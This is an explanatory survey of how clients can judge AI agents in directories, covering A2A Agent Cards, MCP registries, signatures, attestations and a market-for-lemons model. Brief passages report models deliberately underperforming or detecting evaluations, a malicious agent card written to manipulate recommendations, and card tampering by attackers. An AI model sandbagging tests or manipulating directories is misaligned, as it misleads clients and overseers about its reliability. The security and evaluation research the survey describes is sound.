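# Trust and reputation for AI agents: capability descriptions and evidence of reliability

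## What agent directories list and what a client needs to know

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, the program carries it out with an external tool or service, and the model reads the outcome and plans again. One possible step is to hand part of the job to another agent, which the first agent can find by searching an agent directory. An agent directory is any list, registry or marketplace of agents, tools or skills. Its entries are mostly capability descriptions, which are providers' own statements of what their agents can do and how to call them. A provider is the person or organisation that runs an agent and offers it to others, and a client is the person or agent that hands over a task and relies on the result. Work on trust and reputation for AI agents deals with what capability descriptions leave out, chiefly evidence that the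 agent does the job well.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) illustrates the gap with an invented case. A planning agent preparing a contract review searches a registry for an agent to summarise the indemnification clauses, which fix who must compensate whom for a loss. It finds one that advertises this skill, receives a clean, well-organised summary, and puts it into the final document. The summary is wrong because the provider runs a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. A crash, a timeout or an honest refusal would have alerted the planner. Mittal calls a failure that raises no alarm "confident-wrong". The paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

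### Four questions about one summary

The planner needed answers to four questions:

- What does the provider claim the agent can do?
- Who runs the agent?
- How often has it succeeded at this kind of task?
- Is this particular result correct?

The registry entry contained only the provider's claim about what the agent can do. A careless provider can publish the same sentence about indemnification clauses as a careful one, so the entry does not show whether the agent is reliable.

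Suppose the planner confirms from a cryptographic signature that the entry comes from an established legal software company. The signature establishes whom to hold responsible, but not whether the company ever tested the agent on indemnities or which model the agent currently runs on. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by five Ericsson engineers, similarly notes that a certificate for a domain does not by itself establish trust in the agent behind it.

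Suppose next that an independent tester has run the agent on 100 contracts and found 91 of the summaries correct. The planner can now decide whether a 9% error rate is tolerable, but the error rate doesn't show whether the one summary it holds is correct. The test contracts may also have been easier than the planner's. In another of Mittal's illustrations, the agent's accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an average over short contracts would overstate its accuracy on a long one.

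The inference is weak in the other direction too. A lawyer who reads the contract and approves the summary knows that this summary is correct but has learned little about the next one. Even twenty correct summaries in a row are modest evidence of reliability, because an agent that is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all twenty right.

The harder an agent's work is to check, the more a client needs the agent's record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats this "verifiability" as a property of the task. A client can check a mathematical proof or formally verified code automatically, so it can accept the work from an agent it doesn't know. Open-ended research is hard to check, so the client needs either a supplier it already has reason to trust or costly human oversight. The contract summary is closer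 to research, since whoever checks it has to reread the clauses, which is much of the work the planner wanted to delegate.

### Reliability, trustworthiness, trust and reputation

Reliability is the probability that an agent completes a given kind of task correctly. Mittal writes it as r_i(x), where i is the agent and x represents features of the input such as its length or subject. An agent's reliability therefore depends on the task, so a reliability figure means little without a description of the tasks it was measured on.

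Reliability falls along a chain of agents in which each agent works from the previous one's output. If the agents' errors are independent and no later agent corrects them, the chance that the final answer is right is the product of each agent's chance of being right. Three agents that are each right 85% of the time would then give a correct answer about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. A trustworthy agent also keeps to the client's instructions and limits, even when it could gain by cheating. An agent that summarises every contract perfectly and passes the text to a competitor is reliable but untrustworthy. Tests of skill are weak evidence of trustworthiness. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on evaluations, or detected that they were being evaluated, so good conduct under test may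 not carry over to real work. A record of past work can also miss misconduct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that a client may find it hard to trace a leak of private data back to the agent responsible.

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the client's degree of belief that an agent can carry out a task in line with both the stated constraints and the unstated intent. Reputation is the record of an agent's past conduct that others can consult. Two clients can read the same record and reasonably decide differently, because each sets its own threshold. A 91% success rate might be enough for an internal memo but far too low for a merger agreement. An accurate reputation can also mislead, since an agent can build a spotless record by accepting only easy tasks.

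### Opaque agents, and how they differ from human contractors

The planner could have avoided the problem by looking at how the other agent worked, but when one company's agent calls another's, the called agent is normally opaque, meaning that the client cannot inspect its model, instructions or working steps. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, the client does not get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. Providers have commercial reasons for withholding these details, as the model may be proprietary and the instructions a trade secret. Without them, the client may be unable to tell an incompetent agent from a malicious one.

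A client learns little by asking an agent how good it is, because language models tend to be overconfident and providers have an incentive to describe their agents generously. Asking to see the agent's reasoning is not a reliable check either, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer.

People hire human contractors without being able to inspect their thinking. They rely on a contractor being one person, remaining the same person next week, and being unable to easily escape a bad reputation, none of which holds for software.

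A provider can copy an agent any number of times, and different providers can build on the same underlying model, so a second opinion is less useful. Mittal notes that agents built from the same training data and prompts tend to make the same mistakes on the same material, so several of them may misread a clause in the same way.

A provider can also replace an agent's model without updating the description. The record of past successes then belongs, in effect, to a different system. A change in an agent's reliability while its description stays the same is called drift. Clients may never learn of such a change. Where providers just post descriptions at a fixed web address, Jimenez and colleagues find no mechanism for notifying clients who found the agent earlier that its capabilities have changed.

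A provider can also rename an agent. If a new identity takes almost no money or effort to create, an agent with a bad record can return the next day as a newcomer. One party can then also create many Sybil identities, which it controls but presents as independent. Fifty of these can each report a satisfactory purchase from a fifty-first, and a client that counts satisfied customers will count all fifty.

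### The protocols, and what directories check

Much of this traffic uses two protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent find another, hand it a task and get back the result. Each provider publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's skills and how to reach it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, such as a database or a search service. Often an agent receives a task over A2A and uses MCP tools to do it. The Agentic AI Foundation has housed both protocols since August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

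Directories built around these protocols do check some things. Jimenez and colleagues describe several:

| Directory | What it lists | What it checks or adds |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Publicly available MCP servers (programs that offer tools) | That the publisher owns the name it publishes under |
| A2A Registry | A2A agents, on a website for human readers | That the agent is available, at regular intervals |
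| Agent Directory Service | Agents, by skill | A common scheme of 15 broad categories and over 100 skills |

A name check helps establish who runs an agent, an availability check shows that something responds at its address, and sorting by skill makes the provider's claims easier to search. The planner in Mittal's example could have used all three and still received the wrong summary. Mittal also finds that A2A cards and MCP tool listings describe how to call a capability but have no field for how often the call succeeds.

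Technical work on directories usually gives the word "trust" a narrower meaning. Jimenez and colleagues use it for the mechanisms that show whether a client can rely on a name and a description, and their examples are ways of authenticating names, keys and connections.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has considered a working group on finding agents, called *Discovery of Agents With Names*. Its proposed charter leaves methods of evaluating trust, beyond the secure exchange of content, out of the group's initial scope. According to the minutes of the IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026, one speaker argued that the group logically needed to define trust before it defined discovery. Charles Eckel, who reviewed the charter in August, welcomed the exclusion in his comment to the IETF (2026) because it kept the group focused.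 In 2025, Google had similarly named reputation among the topics for further standards that would complement A2A. Leaving trust for later is practical, because a group that must first agree on how to measure quality may never finish a format for addresses, but it means that clients have to get evidence of reliability from somewhere else.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes that directories list a "trust card", which adds certificate details, references to a public log, the agent's current status and a trust level to the capability description. Software that searches the directory could then leave out agents with expired or revoked entries. Most of these additions concern identity and status. The trust level could indicate reliability, but only if whoever assigns it has measured how the agent performs.

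### Attestations, blockchain registries and smart contracts

An attestation is a signed statement about an agent, made by another party or by secure hardware. A testing company might sign a statement that the contract agent summarised 91 of 100 contracts correctly. This is evidence of how often the agent succeeds, but the client has to decide how far to believe the tester. Secure hardware can sign evidence that a particular, unmodified program is running. This protects the client against the program being replaced without notice, but it doesn't show whether the program is any good.

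A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so that no single party can quietly alter an old entry. A blockchain registry stores agents' identities on such a ledger and, in some designs, reports on their past work. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that runs as written once its conditions are met. For example, it can hold the planner's payment and release it when the planner signs its approval.

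These tools make a record hard to tamper with but do not ensure that it is true. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of such designs, lists as one of their limits that quality is judged off the ledger. If the planner approves the faulty summary, the smart contract pays for it and the registry can preserve the approval indefinitely.

### How far agents already buy from other agents

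Agents from different companies work together in commercial products. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and companies use it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Huawei's assistant Celia, for example, hands long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with a payments protocol, AP2, so that shopping agents can deal with merchants' agents. These statements come from the foundation, which hosts A2A, and it does not report the number or value of purchases.

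Its examples also look like dealings between companies that already have some arrangement with each other. Tomašev and colleagues list the choices open to an agent with a task: do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, go to an outside agent it has come to trust, or try a new one. The planner is in the last situation, where a client has the least information about the agent.

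Larger markets of this kind are still a forecast. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that present trends lead towards a vast economy of agents trading with agents, much of it too fast for direct human oversight. In one of their scenarios, a robot offers another a fee for a nearby job, and the second robot pays an online agent for advice on whether the fee is fair. The online agent supports its claim to know the local market with verifiable evidence of how much information it has traded. That evidence would show that the adviser has plenty of information, but the second robot would still have to find out whether the advice is good.

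## The A2A Agent Card: what it says and what a signature adds

An A2A provider publishes its Agent Card as a JSON file (a text file of named fields and values) at a fixed path on its own domain. Clients can fetch the card from there, find it through a registry, or have its address built in. The A2A project froze version 1.0 of the protocol on 12 March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The contract-summary agent from Mittal's example might have the following card, where round brackets mark placeholders.

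```json
{
  "name": "Clause Summariser",
  "description": "Summarises clauses in commercial contracts.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Legal Software",
    "url": "(company website)"
  },
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(address of the agent)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
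  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "key": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "indemnity-summary",
      "name": "Indemnification summary",
      "description": "States which party indemnifies the other, and for what.",
      "tags": ["contracts", "indemnity"]
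    }
  ],
  "signatures": [
    { "protected": "(signature header)", "signature": "(signature)" }
  ]
}
```

### The fields of the card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight of these fields: the name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, input modes, output modes and skills. The provider, security schemes and signatures are optional.

The name and description are free text. The provider chooses the version label, such as 2.1.0, so a client can use it to detect a change in the agent only if the provider updates it. The interfaces list the addresses where the agent accepts requests and the message format each one uses, with the provider's preferred option first.

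The capabilities field lists communication features, such as whether the agent can send partial results while it works, not legal skills. It can also list extensions to the standard protocol and an extended card that the provider shows only to logged-in clients. The input and output modes are file types. This agent takes a PDF and returns plain text. The security schemes set out how a client must identify itself, here with a key that the provider issues. They protect the provider from unknown callers but do little to protect the client from a poor agent.

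Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and the provider can add sample requests. The specification comes closest to addressing reliability when it defines skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at". It doesn't define "likely" or require a success rate or test tasks.

Suppose two companies publish the card above, each with its own name, address and signature. One company's agent summarises 95 of 100 indemnification clauses correctly, and the other's summarises 60 correctly. Both cards are valid and their skill entries are identical, so a client can't tell from the entries which agent is more accurate. Both companies could believe in good faith that their agent is likely to succeed, since each gets more clauses right than wrong.

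The client learns little more after it sends a task, because in A2A the provider's own server reports the task's state. The state "completed" means that the task "has finished successfully", so the wrong summary in Mittal's example would arrive marked as completed. A directory's count of completed tasks would therefore measure how often providers reported success.

### MCP tool entries and the MCP Registry

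An MCP server describes each of its tools with a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the values a caller must supply. It can also include an output schema, which describes the form of the result. For example, a summarising tool's schemas might specify the text of a contract as input and a summary, also text, as output. Software can check that the result matches the output schema, but a wrong summary would pass because it is still text.

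MCP tools can also carry annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. A client can use these hints to decide whether to ask a human before it calls the tool. But the provider writes the hints itself, so the MCP specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts.

The official MCP Registry lists whole servers, giving the name, description, version and download location or address of each. It leaves rating servers and selecting good ones to other directories that reuse its data.

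| What the client wants to know | A2A Agent Card | MCP tool entry | MCP Registry entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Description and list of skills | Description of one tool | Description of the server |
| How do I call it? | Addresses, file types, login method | Input schema, sometimes an output schema | Download location or address |
| Who published it? | Provider field, optional signature | No field | Name whose ownership the registry has checked |
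| How often does it succeed? | No field | No field | No field |

The gap in the last row currently matters more for MCP, because more products use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 20 supported MCP and six supported A2A, all enterprise platforms. An MCP description may also soon be out of date. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), a security study of A2A, points out that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a session. A client may therefore end up using tools other than the ones it vetted.

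### How a provider signs a card

The provider creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but two JSON files can contain the same fields and values in a different order or with different spacing. A signature made for one would fail on the other, so A2A has both parties convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it.

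The provider signs in five steps:

1. It takes out the signatures field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and leaves out optional fields that it never set.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name, removes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers and text in a standard way.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header may also give an address where clients can find the public key.
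4. It encodes the header and the canonical card, joins them with a full stop, and signs the combined text with its private key.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

If h is the encoded header, c the encoded canonical card and k the private key, the signature is s = Sign(k, h.c). A client that receives the card removes the signatures field, rebuilds c by the same rules, obtains the public key and checks s against h.c.

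The first step keeps the streaming field in the sample card's signed text because the provider explicitly set it to false. It would drop an empty list of extensions, because an empty list is the default. If the client's software handled either case differently, it would reject a genuine card.

### What a valid signature proves

A successful signature check shows that someone with the private key signed this exact card. The check fails if anyone has since changed, for example, "States which party indemnifies the other" to "Drafts indemnification clauses".

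To conclude that Example Legal Software signed the card, the client also has to know that the key belongs to the company. The specification lets clients fetch the public key from the address in the header or use a store of keys they already trust. Relying on the address alone is risky, because an attacker can write a false card, sign it with a new key and put the address of that key in the header, and the signature will still verify. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article by a software vendor, therefore recommends that clients also have a policy on whose signatures they accept.

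Under the specification, providers "may" sign cards and clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A client that also accepts unsigned cards will accept a forged card if the attacker deletes its signature. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately.

A signature protects clients that require it to come from a known key. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into a legitimate company's website and replaces its card. This attack is worse than a fraudulent new site because clients may have already vetted the company. But the attacker cannot sign the replacement with the company's private key if the company keeps that key elsewhere. AG2's documentation advises developers to keep the key out of the program that serves the card.

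Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes signing the card earlier, when the company builds its software. An automated build process proves its identity to a public certificate authority, signs the card and attaches a record of how it was made. A public log records the signing. A second system then checks the identity of the program that serves the card. Together, the two systems let a client verify which build process produced the card and that a legitimate program is serving it.

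A correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about what an agent can do, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note. The skill claim can also become out of date after the card is signed. If Example Legal Software replaces its model with a cheaper one at the same address, no field in the card has to change, so the old signature remains valid.

A signature makes it harder for the company to deny that it made the claim. A client who receives a wrong summary can use the signed card to show that the company offered to state which party indemnifies the other. This helps in a dispute if the description is specific enough to show that the work fell short. A description such as "provides advanced legal insights" would help the client very little.

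### How many public cards are signed

Public cards are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. They probably missed agents hosted only on subdomains. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched a narrower group, the websites of companies that offer APIs. Of 22,341 hosts, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card.

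Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every check against version 1.0. That figure is unreliable because Lane marks cards as faulty for using the field name "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires. This error does not affect his finding that 15 providers still used the old location for the card, where a client that follows the current specification would not look.

Neither study reports how many cards were signed. The only available count comes from Pico. *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F* examined cards on 9 May 2026 and found that none of the 17 from other providers was signed. The eighteenth card, which scored highest at 87 out of 100, belonged to Pico's own service, AgentLair. Pico discloses that AgentLair offers the kind of trust records that earn points in the audit. The 17 cards were also not a random sample, and they are too few for a precise estimate.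 Even if 15% of all public cards were signed, a random sample of 17 would contain no signed cards about 6% of the time.

These counts leave out cards used privately. Companies that run agents for each other may exchange cards directly or keep them in internal catalogues, and they may sign those cards more often.

### Identity systems built around cards

Several projects try to identify who is behind an agent more reliably than a signature with an unknown key can. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, puts the case strongly: "Without verified identity, every other security property is built on air." A client that cannot tell one agent from another cannot attach a test result or a complaint to the right one.

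The Agent Name Service builds on the domain name system, which links domain names to internet addresses. An agent gets a name under a domain, and its operator has to show that it controls that domain. A certificate authority then signs a certificate that ties the name to the agent's public key. A transparency log, a public list that its keeper can add to but not alter without detection, records the registration. If someone obtains a false certificate for a company's agent, the company can find it in the log.

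GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to the Agent Name Service, and one of its executives recommends it. GoDaddy would gain if every agent needed a domain name, but there are independent technical reasons for using domain names, which already work across the whole internet. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) argues for them partly by counting the separate lookups a client needs to find and contact an agent. That comparison starts after the client has identified or selected the agent, so it doesn't cover how to choose a good one.

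InterSAGE uses a central registry instead. The registry signs an identity card that binds together an identifier, the agent's public key and the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. It derives the identifier from the developer, the code package and the setting in which the agent runs. An A2A card has no such permission limit. A contract summariser without permission to send email would have one fewer way to leak a contract, however well it summarises.

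Both approaches make an agent easier to identify, but they sometimes reveal more than the provider would like. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an IETF draft, proposes cards with selective disclosure, which let a provider show each client only part of a signed card. The signer replaces each item that may stay hidden with a hash, a short code computed from the item and a random number. To reveal an item, the provider sends the client the item and its random number. The client recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one, so it can check one skill without seeing the others.

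Such a card could also carry test results signed by an independent tester. But the provider would choose which results to reveal, and could show a good score on short contracts while withholding a bad score on long ones. The proposal is still a draft, and the February 2026 version was due to expire on 1 September.

"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" identity checks that banks make. The checker establishes which person or company operates an agent and links that operator to the agent's key. It may also record whom the agent acts for. Much of the interest comes from websites and merchants that want to know which automated visitors to admit. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a card that bots would use to identify themselves to websites. Such identification is still uncommon.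 Only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* publish stable identifying text and network addresses that a website can use to verify them.

In the merchant's case, the seller checks the buyer's agent. The same tools can also work for a client that wants a contract summarised and needs to check the seller.

The best argument for all these systems is accountability. If the contract agent passes a client's documents to a competitor, and the client knows only the agent's internet address, it can do little more than stop using that address. If a certificate connects the agent to a registered company, the client can complain, sue, or ask a directory to remove every agent the company runs. Providers who expect this will take more care beforehand, which gives some protection even to clients that never complain.

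This argument depends on someone noticing the misconduct. The planner in Mittal's example detected none, so it had no grounds for a complaint. Exclusion also has to last, but domains are cheap, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note, and an excluded operator can register another. Checking the company's legal identity makes it harder to return, though the owner may be able to set up another company.

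Identity also does nothing about the ordinary case, in which an honest and easily found company offers a mediocre agent.

### Whether cards should include reliability

An A2A card can already carry such information. A provider can declare an extension in its card, with an identifier, a description and any other values the extension needs, so a group of directories could agree on a reliability extension without changing the core protocol. Pico proposes adding three things to the card: an attestation with a trust score, a link to a record of the agent's past actions, and a link to a service that monitors its behaviour. Mittal has proposed a separate reliability descriptor.

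A standard field would have some advantages over free text. Directories could filter by it, and clients could compare agents on the same measure. It would also force providers to be specific, and a client can hold a company to "91% on commercial leases" more easily than to "highly accurate". If a provider had no figure to report, clients would see an empty field.

The usefulness of a separate accuracy field depends largely on who fills it in. Providers can already put any number they like into a description, and a separate field would make the same number look more official. One of the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected advertised 94.7% accuracy and said that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. Both annotators labelled the card malicious, the only one in the collection to get that label.

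Automated checks of the text can catch some of this. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues inserted ten kinds of manipulation into real cards and asked language models to find them. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97% and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the untouched cards, while the weakest caught about a third. The models and the human annotators were judging the wording, so a false but modest claim, such as "91% correct on commercial leases", could easily look like an honest one.

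An independent tester is a better source than the provider, but the provider still decides what goes into its card. It could commission tests from five firms and publish only the best result. It would therefore be better for the tester or the directory to publish the results where the provider cannot remove them. The tester must still be honest and competent, and somebody has to pay for the tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, which describes Agent Cards as self-claims, warns that requiring a reputation can favour established firms over new ones.

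A figure also needs some way to expire. *WebAgents* (2026), a proposal for distributing agents as software packages, recommends that an evaluation identify the exact package, its settings and the tasks used in the test. It identifies the package by a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the package changes. For the contract agent, a useful record might contain the following:

- 91 correct summaries out of 100
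- the type and length of the contracts, and who judged the summaries
- the digest of the package and the model it used
- the date of the test and a date after which clients should ignore it
- the tester's signature

The raw count matters because 91 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate from about 84% to 95%. When the provider changes the software, its digest no longer matches the one in the record, so the record expires. This works well for a package that the client runs itself. If the agent runs on the provider's computers, the client can't inspect it and would need separate proof that the program behind the address is the one the tester examined. The digest may also stay the same when there is a change in a model that the package calls over the internet.

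Earlier experience suggests that adding fields to a standard may not be enough. OWL-S, which researchers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, was a formal language for describing web services so that software could find and combine them automatically. A description covered what a service did, how it worked step by step and how to call it. It could also include a quality rating, but the client was responsible for verifying it.

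OWL-S found little use outside research. Writing a description required a good knowledge of formal logic, and the provider and the client had to share a formal vocabulary for terms such as "contract" and "party". The effort was worthwhile only if many other services were described in the same way. Meanwhile, programmers could read ordinary documentation and connect the few services they needed by hand.

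Language models remove some of these obstacles because they can read plain descriptions. An A2A provider can write "States which party indemnifies the other" without defining any of the words in logic, and publishing a card takes minutes. Reliability fields would bring back some of the work, because to obtain a success rate, a provider has to run the agent on real contracts and have someone check the answers. Providers are likely to do this only if clients choose agents by their success rates.

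## When claims cannot be checked: the market-for-lemons model

A provider has little reason to pay for testing, or for a better agent, if clients can't see the difference. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how a market can shrink or close when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Mittal argues that agent directories have the same problem and proposes a remedy from the same branch of economics.

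### Akerlof's used cars

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a buyer looking at it does not. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Many owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

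Akerlof gives an example in which this continues until no trade is left. The quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price p of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so a buyer would pay p for a car worth, on average, 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to them, and nobody buys. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so again nobody buys.

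The market is damaged when one side knows more than the other about the quality of each car. It works if both sides can see the quality, and also if neither can, because owners of good cars then have no special reason to keep them off the market.

### Why free claims carry no information

In Mittal's model, a strong provider's agent succeeds with probability r_H and a weak provider's with the lower probability r_L. A fraction λ of providers are strong. A client who can't tell them apart expects the average success rate:

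ρ = λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L

With r_H = 0.92, r_L = 0.55 and equal numbers of each, that average is 73.5%.

Providers earn more, through higher fees or more work, when clients believe they are more reliable. Mittal writes these earnings as B(ρ), where ρ is perceived reliability. If a provider earns $1 a month for each percentage point of perceived reliability, one that clients believe is strong (92%) earns $92 a month and one they believe is weak (55%) earns $55. A weak provider that passes for a strong one therefore gains g = B(r_H) − B(r_L) = $37 a month.

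Descriptions are free and nobody checks them. Mittal's first theorem states that no description can then separate strong providers from weak ones. The proof starts by supposing that one could:

1. Clients believe that agents described as "expert" succeed 92% of the time and that agents described as "basic" succeed 55% of the time.
2. Clients see only the description, so they will believe the same of any provider that calls its agent "expert".
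3. Changing the word costs nothing and raises a provider's earnings from $55 to $92, so every "basic" provider changes it.
4. The "expert" agents are now a mixture of strong and weak ones. Clients who understand this expect 73.5% from them.

In the only stable outcome, every description that agents use leads clients to the same belief. The proof also holds if the descriptions are "91% accurate" and "60% accurate", as long as nobody checks the figures.

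Investment in reliability then stops. A weak provider could, for example, become strong by spending $10 a month on a better model and more careful testing. But clients can't see the improvement, and one provider among many barely changes the average, so it earns $73.50 whether or not it invests, and investing leaves it with $63.50. Every provider makes the same calculation, so none invests and the average success rate falls to 55%. Each provider's earnings fall by $18.50 to $55, which is more than the $10 it saved.

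Strong providers may also leave the directory, as owners of good cars leave the used-car market. A strong provider that can earn $80 a month by selling directly to law firms will not stay in a directory that pays $73.50. If it can earn only $70 elsewhere, it will stay, so good providers do not always leave when buyers cannot check quality.

The theorem assumes that every provider will exaggerate if doing so is profitable. If half the weak providers honestly called their agents "basic", two-thirds of the "expert" agents would be strong and clients could expect about 80% from them. This honesty would make descriptions somewhat informative, but it would reduce the honest providers' earnings.

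### The proposed remedy

Mittal's "Trust Layer" would sit on top of A2A and MCP without changing either protocol. It mainly targets answers that are confident but wrong, which people can detect only by testing the agent or checking the result. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) measures a closely related fault in agents that produce computer-aided designs. Its "silent-failure rate" is the share of attempts in which the agent produces a valid solid shape and reports that it has finished, but the shape fails at least one check against the task.

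As the first part of the remedy, a provider would add a descriptor to its Agent Card or MCP tool entry. For the clause summariser, the descriptor might state a success rate of 0.91, the benchmark behind that figure (with its size and date), the model version, and an expiry date 30 days away. Mittal considers the evidence the most important part, because a bare number is easy to make up.

In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, a signal is credible if it is harder or more expensive to send for those who lack the quality it indicates. In his example, employers can learn something from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to complete. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded Spence, Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz that year's Nobel prize in economics for their work on markets where one side knows more than the other.

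The second part is screening, in which the less informed side sets a test. Before sending a real contract, the client can send one whose correct summary it already knows. It would be wasteful for every client to test the agent this way, so an independent tester can also examine it and sign an attestation. Mittal wants the tester to publish the benchmark, the random seed and a full transcript, so that anyone can repeat the test and expose invented results.

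This partly answers the objection that clients now have to trust the tester. Clients can also compare the tester's figures with their own experience, and a tester could post a bond that it loses if a repeat test shows inflated results. A client that trusts no tester can run its own tests. Mittal concedes that a dishonest provider and tester could profit until clients notice, and that repeating a test does not reveal a biased choice of questions.

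The third part is reputation, a record updated with the agent's real outcomes. When the model version changes, the old evidence no longer counts and the agent needs new tests. This works only if the provider updates the version label or someone else notices the change.

### When screening separates strong providers from weak ones

Mittal's second theorem gives the exact condition. A strong provider pays c_H to obtain a credential, such as an attestation. A weak provider pays c_H + c, where c is the extra cost of faking competence. The credential separates the two under these conditions:

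- c_H ≤ g, so a strong provider gains at least as much from the credential as it pays.
- c > g − c_H, so a weak provider would pay more than it gains.

The main text of the paper gives a simpler condition, c > g. There, c stands for the whole cost of keeping up a false claim, which the appendix writes as c_H + c. The two versions therefore agree about weak providers, and they are identical when a strong provider pays nothing. The simpler version leaves out the limit on what a strong provider can afford. With g at $37, the condition gives these results:

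| Cost to a strong provider (c_H) | Extra cost to a weak one (c) | Total cost to a weak one | Who obtains the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $40 | Strong providers only |
| $10 | $30 | $40 | Strong providers only, although c is below g |
| $10 | $20 | $30 | Both would gain from it, so it separates nobody |
| $45 | $40 | $85 | Neither |

When the credential works, a weak provider will invest in becoming strong if doing so costs no more than g − c_H. If the credential costs $10, the provider would spend up to $27 a month.

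A test makes a credential more expensive for weak providers because their agents fail more often. On a test of 20 new contracts with a pass mark of 17, an agent that is right 92% of the time passes about 93% of the time, while one that is right 55% of the time passes about once in 200 attempts. If each attempt costs $1 and a pass is valid for a month, a strong provider pays about $1 for its credential and a weak one about $200. But if an attempt costs ten cents, the weak provider spends only about $20 to gain $37, so it can profitably keep trying until it passes. The tester therefore has to charge enough to make this unprofitable, limit the number of attempts or publish the failures.

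A client learns much less from a single known-answer task. Mittal estimates that screening requires at most one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task. The weak agent would pass such a test more often than not. A client who initially thought a provider equally likely to be strong or weak should be only about 63% confident that it is strong after one correct answer.

Reputation makes false claims more costly, because a provider loses future income if clients catch it. Mittal puts this loss at roughly δ/(1 − δ) × p × g, where p is the chance of detection in each period and δ is the weight a provider gives to next period's income relative to this period's. With g at $37, δ at 0.9 and a 20% chance of detection, the loss is about $67, which exceeds the $37 gain from the false claim. With a 5% chance, the loss is about $17. The chance of detection may well be low, because nothing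 alerts clients when an answer is confident but wrong. The calculation also assumes that the provider can't return under a new name.

Even a good credential works only if clients treat it as a sign of quality. The model has a second stable outcome in which they do not, so no provider pays for one. Mittal argues that this outcome would not last, because clients would infer that only a strong provider could profit from obtaining the credential.

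People do not always reason so well. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants each made 30 decisions, either alone or by delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. In some groups, the systems had accuracy labels, which were high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. The labels helped participants avoid bad systems, and clearly raised their earnings when three or six of the ten systems were bad. When nine were bad, only one in four high labels belonged to a good system, and the labels did not clearly raise earnings.

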